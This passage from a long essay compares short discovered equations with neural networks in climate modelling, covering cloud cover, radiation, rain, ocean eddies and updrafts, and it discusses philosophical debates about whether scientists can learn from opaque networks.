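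Tuning also changed the formula. The inversion term hardly changed and the formula remained about four times as sensitive to ice, but the constant fell from 0.4435 to 0.118. In the earlier example, with 10 milligrams of liquid, the retuned formula gives no cloud instead of 34 per cent. In the storm simulation, the constant clearly represented a baseline for average conditions. In ICON, it probably also compensates for errors elsewhere in the model, so it no longer describes only clouds.

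Tuning matters just as much for a fair comparison. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) asked ten language models to write formulas for how cloud droplets collide and grow into rain. After several rounds of automatic feedback, 19 of their 100 formulas were more accurate than the best published scheme. When Lamb retuned that scheme on the same simulations, only two were still more accurate, both by a small margin. The best new formula kept part of the older scheme's structure. Grundner and colleagues retuned the existing schemes before comparing them with their formula, so its advantage in cloud cover doesn't come only from newer constants.

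### Is a short formula an explanation?

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations often confuse being short with being understandable. They imagine an experiment in which someone pushes on the end of a beam with force $F$ and finds that it moves by

$$x = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

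where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive constants. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as stiffening when the beam bends a long way. Now let $F$ be the hours a student spends studying and $x$ the student's test score relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but nobody can say what physical process either term stands for. The engineer's understanding came from mechanics, not from the formula.

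Their historical example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were short and very accurate, but Kepler didn't know why they held. Newton later explained them by deriving them from his laws of motion and gravity.

Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a larger model that can. They accept that a new basic principle would not be interpretable when first discovered. They still consider short formulas useful because later scientists are more likely to find a derivation for them.

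The second half of their definition is too broad. The cloud cover formula qualifies because it is an empirical part of a climate model built on physical principles, but a network with 9,345 parameters in the same place would also qualify. Rowan and Doostan accept a similar result for materials, saying that a formula for stored energy would be interpretable even if it were a neural network. That is reasonable if "interpretable" means knowing what a component is for, but knowing this doesn't help a modeller find out why the component produces too little cloud off Peru.

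The first half of the definition is more useful when applied to each term separately. The condensate term comes closest to meeting it, since Grundner and colleagues derived its greater sensitivity to ice from the distributions of ice and liquid, though they took those distributions from a simulation and not from physical laws. The inversion term matches a known mechanism, but nobody has derived its shape. The humidity and temperature term has the least explanation and is mostly just a good fit, yet deleting it reduces the formula's accuracy by far the most.

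The AI researcher John Wentworth makes a related argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A diagram in which "season" affects "rain" and "sprinkler", and both affect "wet sidewalk", seems easy to understand. Replacing the words with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes the diagram hard to understand. Wentworth concludes that the labels made the diagram understandable, and that a label helps only if the variable it is attached to corresponds to the thing the label names. Checking this is as hard for a variable in a diagram as for a neuron that seems to detect trees.

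One reviewer agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. If one model solves a problem using 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to understand. Likewise, even if the variables in the cloud formula had meaningless names, a reader could see that it has three separate parts and work out when each part matters.

The labels on the input variables are also not in doubt, since humidity and temperature are measurable quantities, but the network and the formula share those labels. The formula's advantage is its intermediate labels, such as "inversion", which people added after the search had finished.

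Grundner and colleagues tested the inversion label by removing the term and found that the errors grew most mainly over the ocean, about a kilometre up, where temperature increased with height. Stratocumulus forms in these conditions, so the label fits the simulation well. The label may fit the real atmosphere less well, because a 2.5-kilometre grid is too coarse to simulate these shallow clouds properly. The improvement in ICON's stratocumulus regions is encouraging, but that test replaced the whole scheme at once. Running the tuned model with only the inversion term removed would be a more direct test.

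### The formula and the network

PySR fitted the formula to 5,000 samples of the simulation data and never used a network's predictions. The networks supplied only the list of five variables. The formula is therefore a compact theory of cloud cover in that simulation. Beucler and colleagues describe it as a distillation of what the networks had learned, but nobody has shown that it describes how a network works.

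The formula would not be a very accurate theory of the best network. On the same test data, the formula's typical error is 10.2 points and the network's is 5.5, so their predictions typically differ by somewhere between 4.7 and 15.7 points. Their predictions also differ for very humid air, where the network wrongly reduces cloud cover as humidity rises, a mistake that a theory of the network would have to include.

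To get a formula for the network, researchers could run PySR on the network's predictions instead of the simulation data. They would also need to test whether the formula's terms correspond to anything in the network's activations, because two different calculations can give the same answers.

A modeller who only needs a usable cloud scheme can replace the network with the formula without explaining the network, but the formula has a larger error. Networks with only four of the formula's five variables were still slightly more accurate than the formula, so those four variables contain information that the search for a formula failed to capture. A better search might find a formula that uses this information and reduce the error, or the information might consist of many small exceptions that no short formula can cover.

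## Which climate processes resist a short equation?

When a short equation predicts a process badly, giving a large network the same input variables can help show why. If the network does much better, the relationship may be too complicated for a few terms. If it does no better, the inputs probably lack the necessary information, and a longer equation wouldn't help. Researchers have made this comparison for several processes besides cloud cover, with very different results.

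### Sunlight in a cloudy column

Climate models calculate how much sunlight warms the air at each height. Under a clear sky this is fairly easy. If light of one wavelength enters the atmosphere with strength $I_0$, the strength that remains is

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures how much absorbing gas the light has passed through.

Clouds also reflect light, and a higher cloud can send it back down again. Suppose two cloud layers let through the shares $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the light that reaches them and reflect the shares $r_1$ and $r_2$. Adding up all the bounces between them gives the share that gets through both:

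$$T = \frac{t_1 t_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}$$

If each layer lets through half the light and reflects the other half, a third gets through both. Without the bounces it would be a quarter. For three layers the formula is already

$$T = \frac{t_1 t_2 t_3}{(1 - r_1 r_2)(1 - r_2 r_3) - r_1 r_3 t_2^2}$$

The rule for adding a layer never changes, but the formula for the whole column gets longer each time.

Beucler and colleagues compared networks that imitate the sunlight calculation in an American weather model. The inputs are 22 quantities at each of 127 heights, plus four numbers for the whole column of air, and the output is the heating rate at each height. They scored the networks separately on about 14,000 dry, cloudless columns with a low sun and on about 13,000 columns with several cloud layers.

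Ordinary networks, which have no information about which heights are adjacent, had typical errors of 0.4 to 0.6°C per day under clear skies and 0.8 to 1.0°C per day in the cloudy columns. Making them a hundred times larger cut the squared error under clear skies by less than half. Networks that combined only three neighbouring heights at a time had even larger errors. The smallest network that performed well had 54,786 parameters and was about as accurate as networks ten times its size. Its typical error was below 0.32°C per day even in the cloudy columns.

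The design of this network follows the physics. At each height $\eta$,

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\begin{pmatrix}F_\uparrow\\F_\downarrow\end{pmatrix} = R\,(F_\uparrow, F_\downarrow, X_\eta)$$

where $F_\uparrow$ and $F_\downarrow$ are the upward and downward flows of sunlight, $X_\eta$ describes the air and cloud at that height, and $R$ is the same rule everywhere. The network therefore works through the column once downwards and once upwards, applying one learned rule per direction at every height.

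A process can obey a short, local law even when the map from its inputs to its outputs takes a long description. Radiation is a favourable case, because the program that produced the training data follows such a law exactly and the designers knew which structure to build in. Even then, the learned rule has tens of thousands of parameters, so only its structure is compact.

### Rain and the arrangement of moisture

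For tropical rain, the main difficulty is missing information. Beucler and colleagues averaged ten days of a global simulation, with grid cells about 4 kilometres wide, over cells 139 kilometres wide to mimic a coarse climate model. They trained networks to predict how hard it was raining over the tropical ocean from six of these averages, including total water vapour in the column and sea surface temperature. The best network explained about half the variation in rainfall, even though the largest had about 600,000 parameters.

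The averages leave out how the moisture is arranged. The same amount of water vapour can be spread evenly over a cell or concentrated in one corner, where it feeds a cluster of storms. Adding a map of the moisture in 1,024 smaller cells raised the share explained to about 90 per cent. The network compressed this map into two numbers before predicting the rain, so the arrangement seems to matter in only a few ways. Nobody has yet written a formula for the two numbers.

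A coarse climate model doesn't have such a map, but it can store its recent states. Networks given the six current averages and those from 15 and 30 minutes earlier explained about 70 per cent of the variation. Beucler and colleagues argue that earlier states would add nothing if the fine-scale state were fully known. Averaging removes the fine detail, so earlier states provide indirect evidence of how the moisture is arranged now.

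The benefit may be smaller in a running climate model, where the earlier states would contain errors that the network had helped to cause. The experiment also left out samples with almost no rain, so it tested predictions of how hard it rains but not of whether rain starts.

### A formula for ocean eddies

Ocean eddies are swirls of water that range from about 100 kilometres across near the equator to 10 kilometres near the poles, too small for most climate models to resolve. They carry momentum and can return energy to the large currents, a process called backscatter. As Zheng and colleagues describe, Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton used sparse regression in 2020 to search for a formula for the eddies' effect. In this method, people supply a long list of candidate terms, and the program deletes terms until only a few remain.

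The formula they found resembles one from the 1970s, which has a simple origin. A model stores only the average velocity $\bar u$ in each cell, but the momentum that the water carries depends on the average of $u^2$. If the velocity changes steadily across a cell of width $\Delta$, the difference is

$$\overline{u^2} - \bar u^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial x}\right)^2$$

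For example, if the velocity rises linearly from 0 to 0.6 metres per second across the cell, the average of the squares is 0.12 and the square of the average is 0.09. The difference, 0.03, is $0.6^2/12$.

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, repeated the search on two-dimensional turbulence and on fluid heated from below. From 546 candidate terms for momentum, the program kept selecting the two-dimensional version of this formula. In turbulence, the predicted pattern correlated with the true one at about 0.99. For heat, the program found the same form with a temperature gradient in place of one velocity gradient. This makes sense, because the derivation works for the average of any product.

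The formula also depends on how the researchers blur the detailed simulation to obtain "true" values. The constant was close to 1/12 for two common methods and 1/6 when they used both together. With a third method, which removes all detail below a sharp cutoff, they found no reliable formula. The effect of the unresolved eddies therefore depends partly on the blurring method, and researchers who propose a compact theory of it have to state which method they assume.

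### Why an accurate formula crashed the simulation

When Jakhar and colleagues put the formula into a coarse simulation, every run became unstable. Small-scale noise grew until the simulation broke down.

In two dimensions, the cause is an exact cancellation. Let $a$ be the rate at which the flow stretches a patch of fluid, $b$ the rate at which it shears it, and $\zeta$ the rate at which it spins it. With $k = \Delta^2/12$, the formula gives $\tau_{xx} - \tau_{yy} = -k\zeta b$ and $\tau_{xy} = \tfrac12 k\zeta a$ for the momentum fluxes $\tau$. Apart from its sign, the energy that passes between the resolved and unresolved motion is then

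$$\tfrac12(\tau_{xx}-\tau_{yy})\,a + \tau_{xy}\,b = -\tfrac12 k\zeta ab + \tfrac12 k\zeta ab = 0$$

The formula reproduces the pattern of the fluxes almost exactly but transfers no energy. It neither drains energy from the smallest resolved motions nor returns any to the large ones. All of the energy transfer comes from the small part of the flux that the formula misses, and including that part would barely improve a formula's score in a search that rewards only a close match to the flux.

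Zanna and Bolton's simulations were stable only after they weakened the formula's output. In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*, Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried smoothing the output instead. In one direction, their filter replaces each value with the sum of half that value and a quarter of each neighbouring value. A pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 from cell to cell becomes exactly zero, while broad patterns hardly change. They applied the two-dimensional version four times at each step, in an ocean model with a separate friction term to remove small-scale energy.

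The smoothed formula improved the simulated ocean's average state and energy distribution compared with existing backscatter schemes. It worked at several resolutions with the same setting and took about 4 per cent of the running time. But the two test oceans were idealised, with no heating or cooling at the surface, and the more complex one needed further changes to stay stable.

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, changed the search. They scored candidates on energy transfer as well as on the flux itself, and the program then selected one more term. In one direction, the new formula is

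$$\tau = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \frac12\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2\left(\frac{\partial^2 \bar u}{\partial x^2}\right)^2$$

The extra term is the next one in the same Taylor series, so someone could have derived it decades ago. It recovers about 62 per cent of the true energy transfer. Simulations with the new formula stayed stable and reproduced rare, extreme swirls, provided the grid captured more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid spins. The tests covered four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence, all considerably simpler than the ocean.

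Adding one term changed the simulation much more than it changed the fit, so the formula that made the simulation crash was only slightly too short. Its designers should have measured the error in the simulation, not in the fit.

### Monsoon rain and rising air

Two papers from 2026 compare short equations with networks directly. The table gives the share of the variation that each explained.

| Process | Best short equation | Network |
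|---|---|---|
| Monsoon rain over South Asia | 42% | 50% with compressed profiles, 58% with full profiles |
| Fastest updraft in a storm, from conditions beforehand | 47% | 45% |
| Fastest updraft in a storm, from conditions inside the cloud at the time | 89% | 91% |

For *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, Savannah Ferretti and colleagues used 21 summers of ERA5 data. Rain depends on the air at many heights, which gives a search program too many variables. They therefore trained a network to reduce each profile to one weighted average, then searched for a formula in these averages. The formula for the state of the air alone is

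$$P = e^{\lambda \max(M,\,I)^3} - 1$$

where $P$ is the rainfall over three hours (zero if the result is negative), $M$ measures how moist the lower atmosphere is, $I$ measures how readily air near the ground will rise, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Only the larger of $M$ and $I$ counts. A widely used measure of buoyancy adds moisture and instability together, but versions of the formula that added them fitted slightly worse. All three runs of the search found the same structure.

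This formula explains 32 per cent of the variation. A correction for the heat that rises from the surface and the energy of the air just above it raises this to 42 per cent. Nearly all of the gain is over the ocean, where the share explained rises from 34 to 52 per cent. Over land, afternoon storms build on the morning's heating, so the same state of the air can bring different amounts of rain at different times of day.

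The equation is about a thousandth as complex as the networks, but even the full network leaves 42 per cent of the variation unexplained. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from information missing from the input variables. ERA5's rainfall data also come from a physics-based model with its own convection scheme, so the equation may partly describe that scheme.

*Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE*, by Bety Pechacova and colleagues, looks at the speed of rising air in simulated storms. CAPE is the energy that a rising parcel of air could gain from its buoyancy. The search rediscovered the textbook rule that speed grows with the square root of CAPE, but this explained only a quarter of the variation across five simulated climates and almost none within any one of them. The best equation for predicting a storm's fastest updraft also uses $w$, the average vertical speed of the air in the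 lowest kilometre half an hour earlier:

$$w_{\max} = 13.5\left[1 + \left(\frac{|w|}{0.12}\right)^{0.78}\ln\left(\frac{\text{CAPE}+710}{796}\right)\right]$$

With an average CAPE of 796 joules per kilogram, the predicted maximum speed is about 22 metres per second if $w$ is 0.12 metres per second, but only about 15 if $w$ is 0.01. So the two variables interact, and high CAPE has little effect without rising air near the ground.

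The much better equation in the last row of the table uses the highest pressure disturbance and the largest amount of condensed water in the cloud at the moment of the fastest updraft, so it can describe a mature storm but not forecast one. The comparison with the networks slightly favours both equations, because Pechacova and colleagues fitted the equations' constants to all five climates but tested each network on a climate it had not seen.

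### What makes a process compressible?

These cases allow a rough test of five properties that might make it possible to describe a process with a short equation: locality, few interacting variables, little memory, a wide gap between large and small scales, and known variables. There are only a few cases, and researchers probably chose some of them because they expected an equation to work.

A process is easier to describe with a short equation when it depends only on local conditions, as the eddy formula does by using only the gradients at one point. Some processes that depend on distant conditions can also be simplified. Monsoon rain depends on a deep layer of air, yet three weighted averages preserve most of the network's skill. A short equation seems to be able to handle distant conditions when a simple average can combine them. Sunlight seems harder because it depends on clouds throughout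 the column, and the effect of each layer depends on all the others.

The successful equations combine few variables at a time. The eddy formula multiplies gradients in pairs, and no term in the cloud cover formula has more than two variables. But this evidence is partly circular, because search programs penalise long formulas and would rarely return one with ten interacting variables even if it were correct. The performance gap between an equation and a network with the same inputs is a better guide to whether a process resists a short equation. This gap is small for updrafts and about eight percentage points for the monsoon.

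Memory clearly matters for tropical rain. In two-dimensional turbulence, Jakhar and colleagues (2025) included memory terms among their 930 candidates, and the program never selected one. Such a result can mislead, because a search can miss time dependence if the data are stored too far apart in time. This happened in *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026), which compares a learned eddy formula with one from theory that changes explicitly with time.

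A gas has a simple pressure law because its molecules are far smaller and faster than anything a pressure gauge responds to. None of the processes here has such a wide gap in scale. Storm clusters, for example, can be as wide as a grid cell and last for hours. The eddy formula instead relies on the scales being close. It extends the resolved flow smoothly to slightly smaller scales, and it fails when the grid misses too much of the eddy motion. The hardest processes may be those in between, whose unresolved structures are too large to average out and too irregular to extrapolate from the resolved flow.

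Knowing the right variables seems to matter most. Two numbers that describe the arrangement of moisture greatly improve predictions of tropical rain, and using the upward and downward flows of light as variables reduces a complicated calculation to one repeated rule. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) describes equation discovery as mainly valuable for finding missing terms in established laws. Earlier scientists have already identified most of the variables in those laws.

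A network can also find variables, but this may only move the complexity from the equations into the network. In *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026) used a network to reduce maps of sea surface temperature to a few learned variables, then searched for equations in those variables. They found a simple linear system with a cycle of 1.01 years, which is clearly the seasonal cycle. The equations are short, but turning their variables back into a map still requires the network. In one of their tests on a known chaotic system, the search also became less reliable as the amount of data grew, because some candidate terms were almost interchangeable.

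### Equations under new forcing

A discovered equation summarises the conditions in its data and may fail when something new drives the climate, such as more carbon dioxide. In a small example from the storm simulations, Pechacova and colleagues refitted the equation for predicting updrafts without data from the coldest climate, then tested it on that climate. Its typical error was 3.8 metres per second. The standard deviation of the speeds there was 3.1, so always guessing their average would have been more accurate. Leaving out any one of the other four climates raised the error in that climate by less than 5 per cent.

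An equation can also fail because one variable stands in for another. In the monsoon equation, more heat rising from the sea goes with heavier rain, but this heat flow depends on the wind and on how much warmer the sea is than the air. Ferretti and colleagues caution that the heat term may partly reflect these influences, and that rain can change the heat flow. If warming altered the usual relationship between wind and heat flow, the equation could predict the wrong rainfall even though every term still looked reasonable. The test years, 2018 to 2020, came straight after the years used for fitting, so they could not reveal this problem.

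The eddy formula is safer in this respect because its constants come from the averaging, not the fluid. Jakhar and colleagues found nearly the same values when they changed the forcing and turbulence strength. But a change in the flow could move more of the swirl to scales that the grid misses, and the simulation could become unstable even with the correct constants.

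## Can scientists learn about the climate from a network they do not understand?

Where no short equation is accurate enough, scientists may have to use a network instead. They may still learn something about the climate from it, but philosophers disagree about how much, and about whether scientists must understand the network first.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that the main obstacle to understanding is weak evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan calls this weakness in the evidence "link uncertainty".

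The main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Coins of two types sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where it is heavily outnumbered. Sullivan's argument has five steps:

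1. Understanding how a model works is different from understanding the thing it models. Anyone can follow Schelling's rule without knowing why real cities are segregated.
2. On its own, the model gives only a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. A how-actually explanation needs evidence that people really move for this reason. Researchers found some limited evidence years later, without changing the model.
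3. Many details of how a model runs make no difference. Schelling's works equally well with coins or on a computer, and nobody needs to know which coin moved when.
4. A model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but they know more than that about a neural network. They know how they trained and tested it, and saliency maps give a rough idea of which inputs it relies on.
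5. What mainly limits understanding with a network is therefore link uncertainty.

Sullivan supports the conclusion by comparing three about equally opaque networks. The first recognises skin cancer in photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it explains less. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It relies partly on grooming and pose, so it cannot explain the origins of sexual orientation.

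The comparison shows that evidence for the link matters, but it can't show whether opacity matters, because opacity is the same in all three cases. A better test would keep the link the same and vary the opacity. Climate researchers came close to this when they fitted the cloud cover formula and the networks to the same storm simulation. Opacity made a difference there, because the best network was more accurate but the formula led the researchers to work out why ice counts for more than liquid.

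### Right for the wrong reasons

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that explaining something with a network requires a better understanding of the network than anyone now has. They reject the comparison with Schelling's model because Schelling chose a rule that fits in a sentence, whereas nobody chose the rule that a trained network follows. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits, there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible inputs. Nobody can list the right answer for each one or summarise the network's answers in a short rule. Saliency maps are little help, because each describes the network's response near a single input, and some methods produce similar maps even after researchers scramble the network's parameters.

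Their main argument is that a network can predict well by relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause. For example, a climate network could score well on past data by using rising carbon dioxide as an indicator of the date. Anyone who took that success as evidence of a physical cause would be misled.

Sullivan could answer that this is just link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that link uncertainty can't be separated from not knowing how the network works. Someone who finds out which features a network relies on learns how it works and also reduces the link uncertainty.

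Both sides of this exchange want to know what the network relies on, and their remaining disagreement is largely about how much work it takes to find out. Sullivan accepts that the high-level features a model relies on matter, even if its inner details do not. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan adds that when mistakes would have serious consequences, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model. Finding out what GraphCast relies on has taken a great deal of work, and most of its features still have no description.

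### Learning only from outputs

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart asked what people understand if they have trained a network and know only its outputs. Suppose the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, they need an explanation that is at least roughly correct and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. They must also accept the explanation, have good reason to do so, and be able to use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

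The network's forecast amounts to the following argument:

1. At the start, the temperature, pressure and other variables had the values $x$.
2. The later values depend on the earlier ones through the function $f$.
3. The later values are therefore $f(x)$.

Here $f$ stands for everything the network computes. The argument may be sound, but its second line contains no law or cause. $f$ may break down into laws, but someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept, justify or use.

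A physics-based model also has more steps than anyone can follow, which makes it opaque in Humphreys' sense. But its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so they know its results rest on those laws. Beisbart concludes that the real problem with networks is that nobody can describe what they do in terms of the atmosphere, rather than the number of steps. Stronger evidence for the link wouldn't solve this, because a network could track every correlation in the weather and scientists might still not be able to tell whether it contains an explanation.

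Researchers have found a law inside a network at least once. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the team had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion.

Scientists can also learn from a model by changing its inputs and comparing the results. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this in 2020 with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They ran it with and without human influences on the Earth's energy balance, and it reproduced the observed warming only when those influences were included. This is evidence that human activity is a cause of the warming, and scientists can get it without looking inside the model. But the model must have the relationship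 right, and the altered input must not be standing in for a cause the model omits. Even then, the experiment identifies a cause but doesn't show how it produces the warming. Climate scientists can explain that because they already know from physics how greenhouse gases trap heat.

### Five criteria of understanding

In *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020) treat understanding as a matter of degree. They set out five criteria for it and use them to assess what scientists gain and lose by adding statistics or neural networks to a physics-based climate model.

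Their statistical example is downscaling, which turns coarse climate simulations into local projections. The Swiss climate scenarios of 2018 used a method called quantile mapping, which compares the range of simulated temperatures with the range at a weather station from 1981 to 2010. Suppose the warmest tenth of days starts at 24°C in the simulation and at 27°C at the station. The method then changes a simulated 24°C to 27°C, and applies the same correction to simulated future days. This assumes that the model's errors will not change as the climate does.

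Their neural network example is CBRAIN, which Pierre Gentine and colleagues built in 2018 from a physics-based model called SPCAM. SPCAM is slow because it runs a small cloud simulation inside every grid cell. Gentine and colleagues trained networks on one simulated year of an ocean-covered planet, replaced the cloud simulations with them, and tested the result against a second year. CBRAIN agreed well with SPCAM and ran about ten times faster.

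| Criterion | Physics-based model | With statistical downscaling | With networks for clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility: can users learn to anticipate the model's behaviour by changing it? | To some extent | Less, because the answers may be statistical artefacts | Less still, perhaps, because tiny changes to an input can cause large errors |
| Representational accuracy: does it capture the physical processes? | Yes, with simplifications | No improvement, because it corrects errors without modelling their causes | Less, because the networks only imitate the outputs |
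| Empirical accuracy: do its results match observations? | Partly, with known errors | Better in principle | About as well as SPCAM, and potentially for longer periods |
| Physical consistency: do its results obey known laws? | Easier to check | No guarantee | No guarantee, and CBRAIN does not strictly conserve energy or moisture |
| Domain of validity: do users know where it works? | To some extent | Hard to tell for a changed climate | Probably less than for SPCAM |

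In the Swiss scenarios, quantile mapping tends to increase the simulated warming along the Alpine ridge and reduce it in the valleys, a statistical artefact with no straightforward physical reason.

Jebeile and colleagues conclude that networks are not a sharp break with older statistical methods, since both tend to improve predictions while doing somewhat worse on the other four criteria. That seems right for the two cases they studied, but it may not hold for every network. CBRAIN's accuracy means agreement with SPCAM, because there are no observations of a planet without land. Its failure to conserve energy and moisture is avoidable, since Levine and colleagues' convection network conserves energy and water by construction. Both methods that Jebeile and colleagues studied also keep a physics-based model around them. GraphCast does not, so it would probably do worse on representational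 accuracy.

### Suggestions that scientists can check

Duede thinks a network's opacity matters mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding. If they treat the output as a suggestion and justify the result by other means, they don't need to understand the network.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to an algebraic property called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then found that three of the measurements contributed most to its accuracy. They used these to guess a formula, looked for knots that didn't fit it, corrected it and proved the corrected version without relying on the network.

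Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The existing theory scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. This suggested which quantities a better theory should include. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a two-parameter model, which showed that the network was much larger than necessary.

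Climate scientists used networks in a similar way when they searched for the cloud cover formula. The networks helped them choose five input variables, but the evidence for the formula comes from its fit to the data, physical constraints and tests in a running climate model.

This approach works less well when people need the forecast itself. No proof can confirm a projection of rainfall in 2100, and nobody can observe that rainfall yet. Doboszewski and Elder, who study images of black holes, argue that scientists should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. With such checks, they see little need to make the methods interpretable. The checks may be enough to show that a result is reliable, but they don't explain it.

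### What the parts of a network stand for

Scientists could learn more from a network if its parts corresponded to parts of the climate. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a network as a whole represents the system it models, because its inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities. But Duede sees no good reason to believe, in general, that individual neurons, layers or weights stand for particular parts of that system. At most, scientists can treat a network as a highly idealised model, like a lattice gas, which simulates a fluid with simple rules on a grid. The simulated large-scale flow is realistic, although most of the model's parts have no counterpart in a real fluid.

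Duede considers two common reasons for believing that the parts do have such meanings. One is that later layers build on earlier ones, as complex concepts build on simple ones. But this shows only that each layer transforms the information it receives. The other is that the meanings are spread across many neurons. But if every neuron helps to represent everything, retraining the network can change what each neuron contributes, so there is little reason to expect any single neuron to have a definite meaning.

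The evidence from GraphCast supports Duede's view of single neurons, at least for tropical cyclones, which no single neuron tracked well. But one feature, a direction across many neurons, did track them, and strengthening it made Hurricane Ida stronger in the forecast in a physically plausible way. Duede asks for evidence that doesn't assume the network has meaningful parts. This experiment provides some, because the feature could have failed to match the storms or to affect the forecast. The result is good reason to think that at least one part of GraphCast roughly represents something specific in the atmosphere.

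One such feature doesn't refute Duede's general claim, which is about what scientists may assume before they test a network. Some of GraphCast's features follow the model's mesh instead of the weather. Scientists can reasonably give a feature a physical meaning once it has passed tests like these, but not before.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, also compares networks to highly idealised toy models, but is more hopeful about networks because scientists can learn from toy models that barely resemble their targets. The comparison is limited because people learn from Schelling's model by seeing how its rule produces segregation, and they can't yet see how GraphCast's parameters produce its forecasts.

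### A correct drought forecast

A hypothetical network uses August sea temperatures, winds and soil moisture to predict rainfall in East Africa from October to December. It predicts 40 per cent less rain than normal, and a drought follows.

One correct prediction is weak evidence, because if droughts come one year in five, anyone who predicts one has a one-in-five chance of being right by luck. After many correct predictions, a scientist would know that conditions in August contain enough information to predict these droughts. That would be a discovery about the climate made without understanding the network, but it wouldn't explain why the rains failed.

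Meteorologists know that these rains often fail during La Niña, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cool. For Sullivan, this knowledge would reduce the link uncertainty, so the network might help explain the drought. Räz and Beisbart would ask whether the network relied on the Pacific at all. If rainfall had declined over the training years, the network might have learned to predict drought whenever some steadily rising input indicated that the year was recent. Its forecast would then be correct, but the way it was made would not help explain the drought. Someone who has only the forecast can't tell whether the network used the Pacific or the trend.

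The scientist can run the forecast again with the Pacific at its average temperature. If the predicted shortfall drops from 40 per cent to 10, most of the forecast drought depended on the Pacific, at least in the network. But conditions in the Indian Ocean often change along with those in the Pacific, so changing only the Pacific may produce a combination that was rare in the training data. The criteria of Jebeile and colleagues also suggest checking whether the forecast conserves water and whether the network has done well in similar conditions.

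To know why the rains failed, the scientist needs a mechanism and evidence that it operated that year. The usual explanation is that a cool Pacific changes the circulation of air along the equator, making air sink over East Africa and suppressing rain. The scientist can check weather observations for this change and repeat the experiment in a physics-based model with an average Pacific. If both support the explanation, the scientist knows why the drought happened and roughly what would have happened without La Niña. As in Duede's examples, the scientist used the network to decide where to look, and the explanation rests on other evidence.

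Not understanding the network would matter more if it had predicted a drought that no known mechanism could explain. Changing the inputs might show that the forecast depended on soil moisture in one region and winds in another, but not how the two were connected. Researchers could then search the network's activations for a feature that responds to both, and change that feature to see whether the predicted rain returns. If the rain returned, they would know something about how the network made its forecast, but they would still have to check whether the same process occurs in the atmosphere.

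## Can a model be trusted in a climate unlike its training data?

Forecasters can use a network they don't understand as long as its forecasts, which they can check within days or months, remain accurate. A projection for 2100 has no such record, so trust in it has to rest on something else.

Success on past weather is weak evidence about a warmer climate, because two networks can agree on everything in the record and disagree outside it. Suppose one network calculates a quantity correctly, and another does the same but can never go above a ceiling $c$:

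$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(x, c)$$

If nothing in the record exceeded $c$, testing on the record can't distinguish the two formulas, though anyone who could read them would notice the ceiling. Nobody can read GraphCast that way, so researchers have to find its ceilings by experiment.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data without the strongest storms and then tested it on such storms. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

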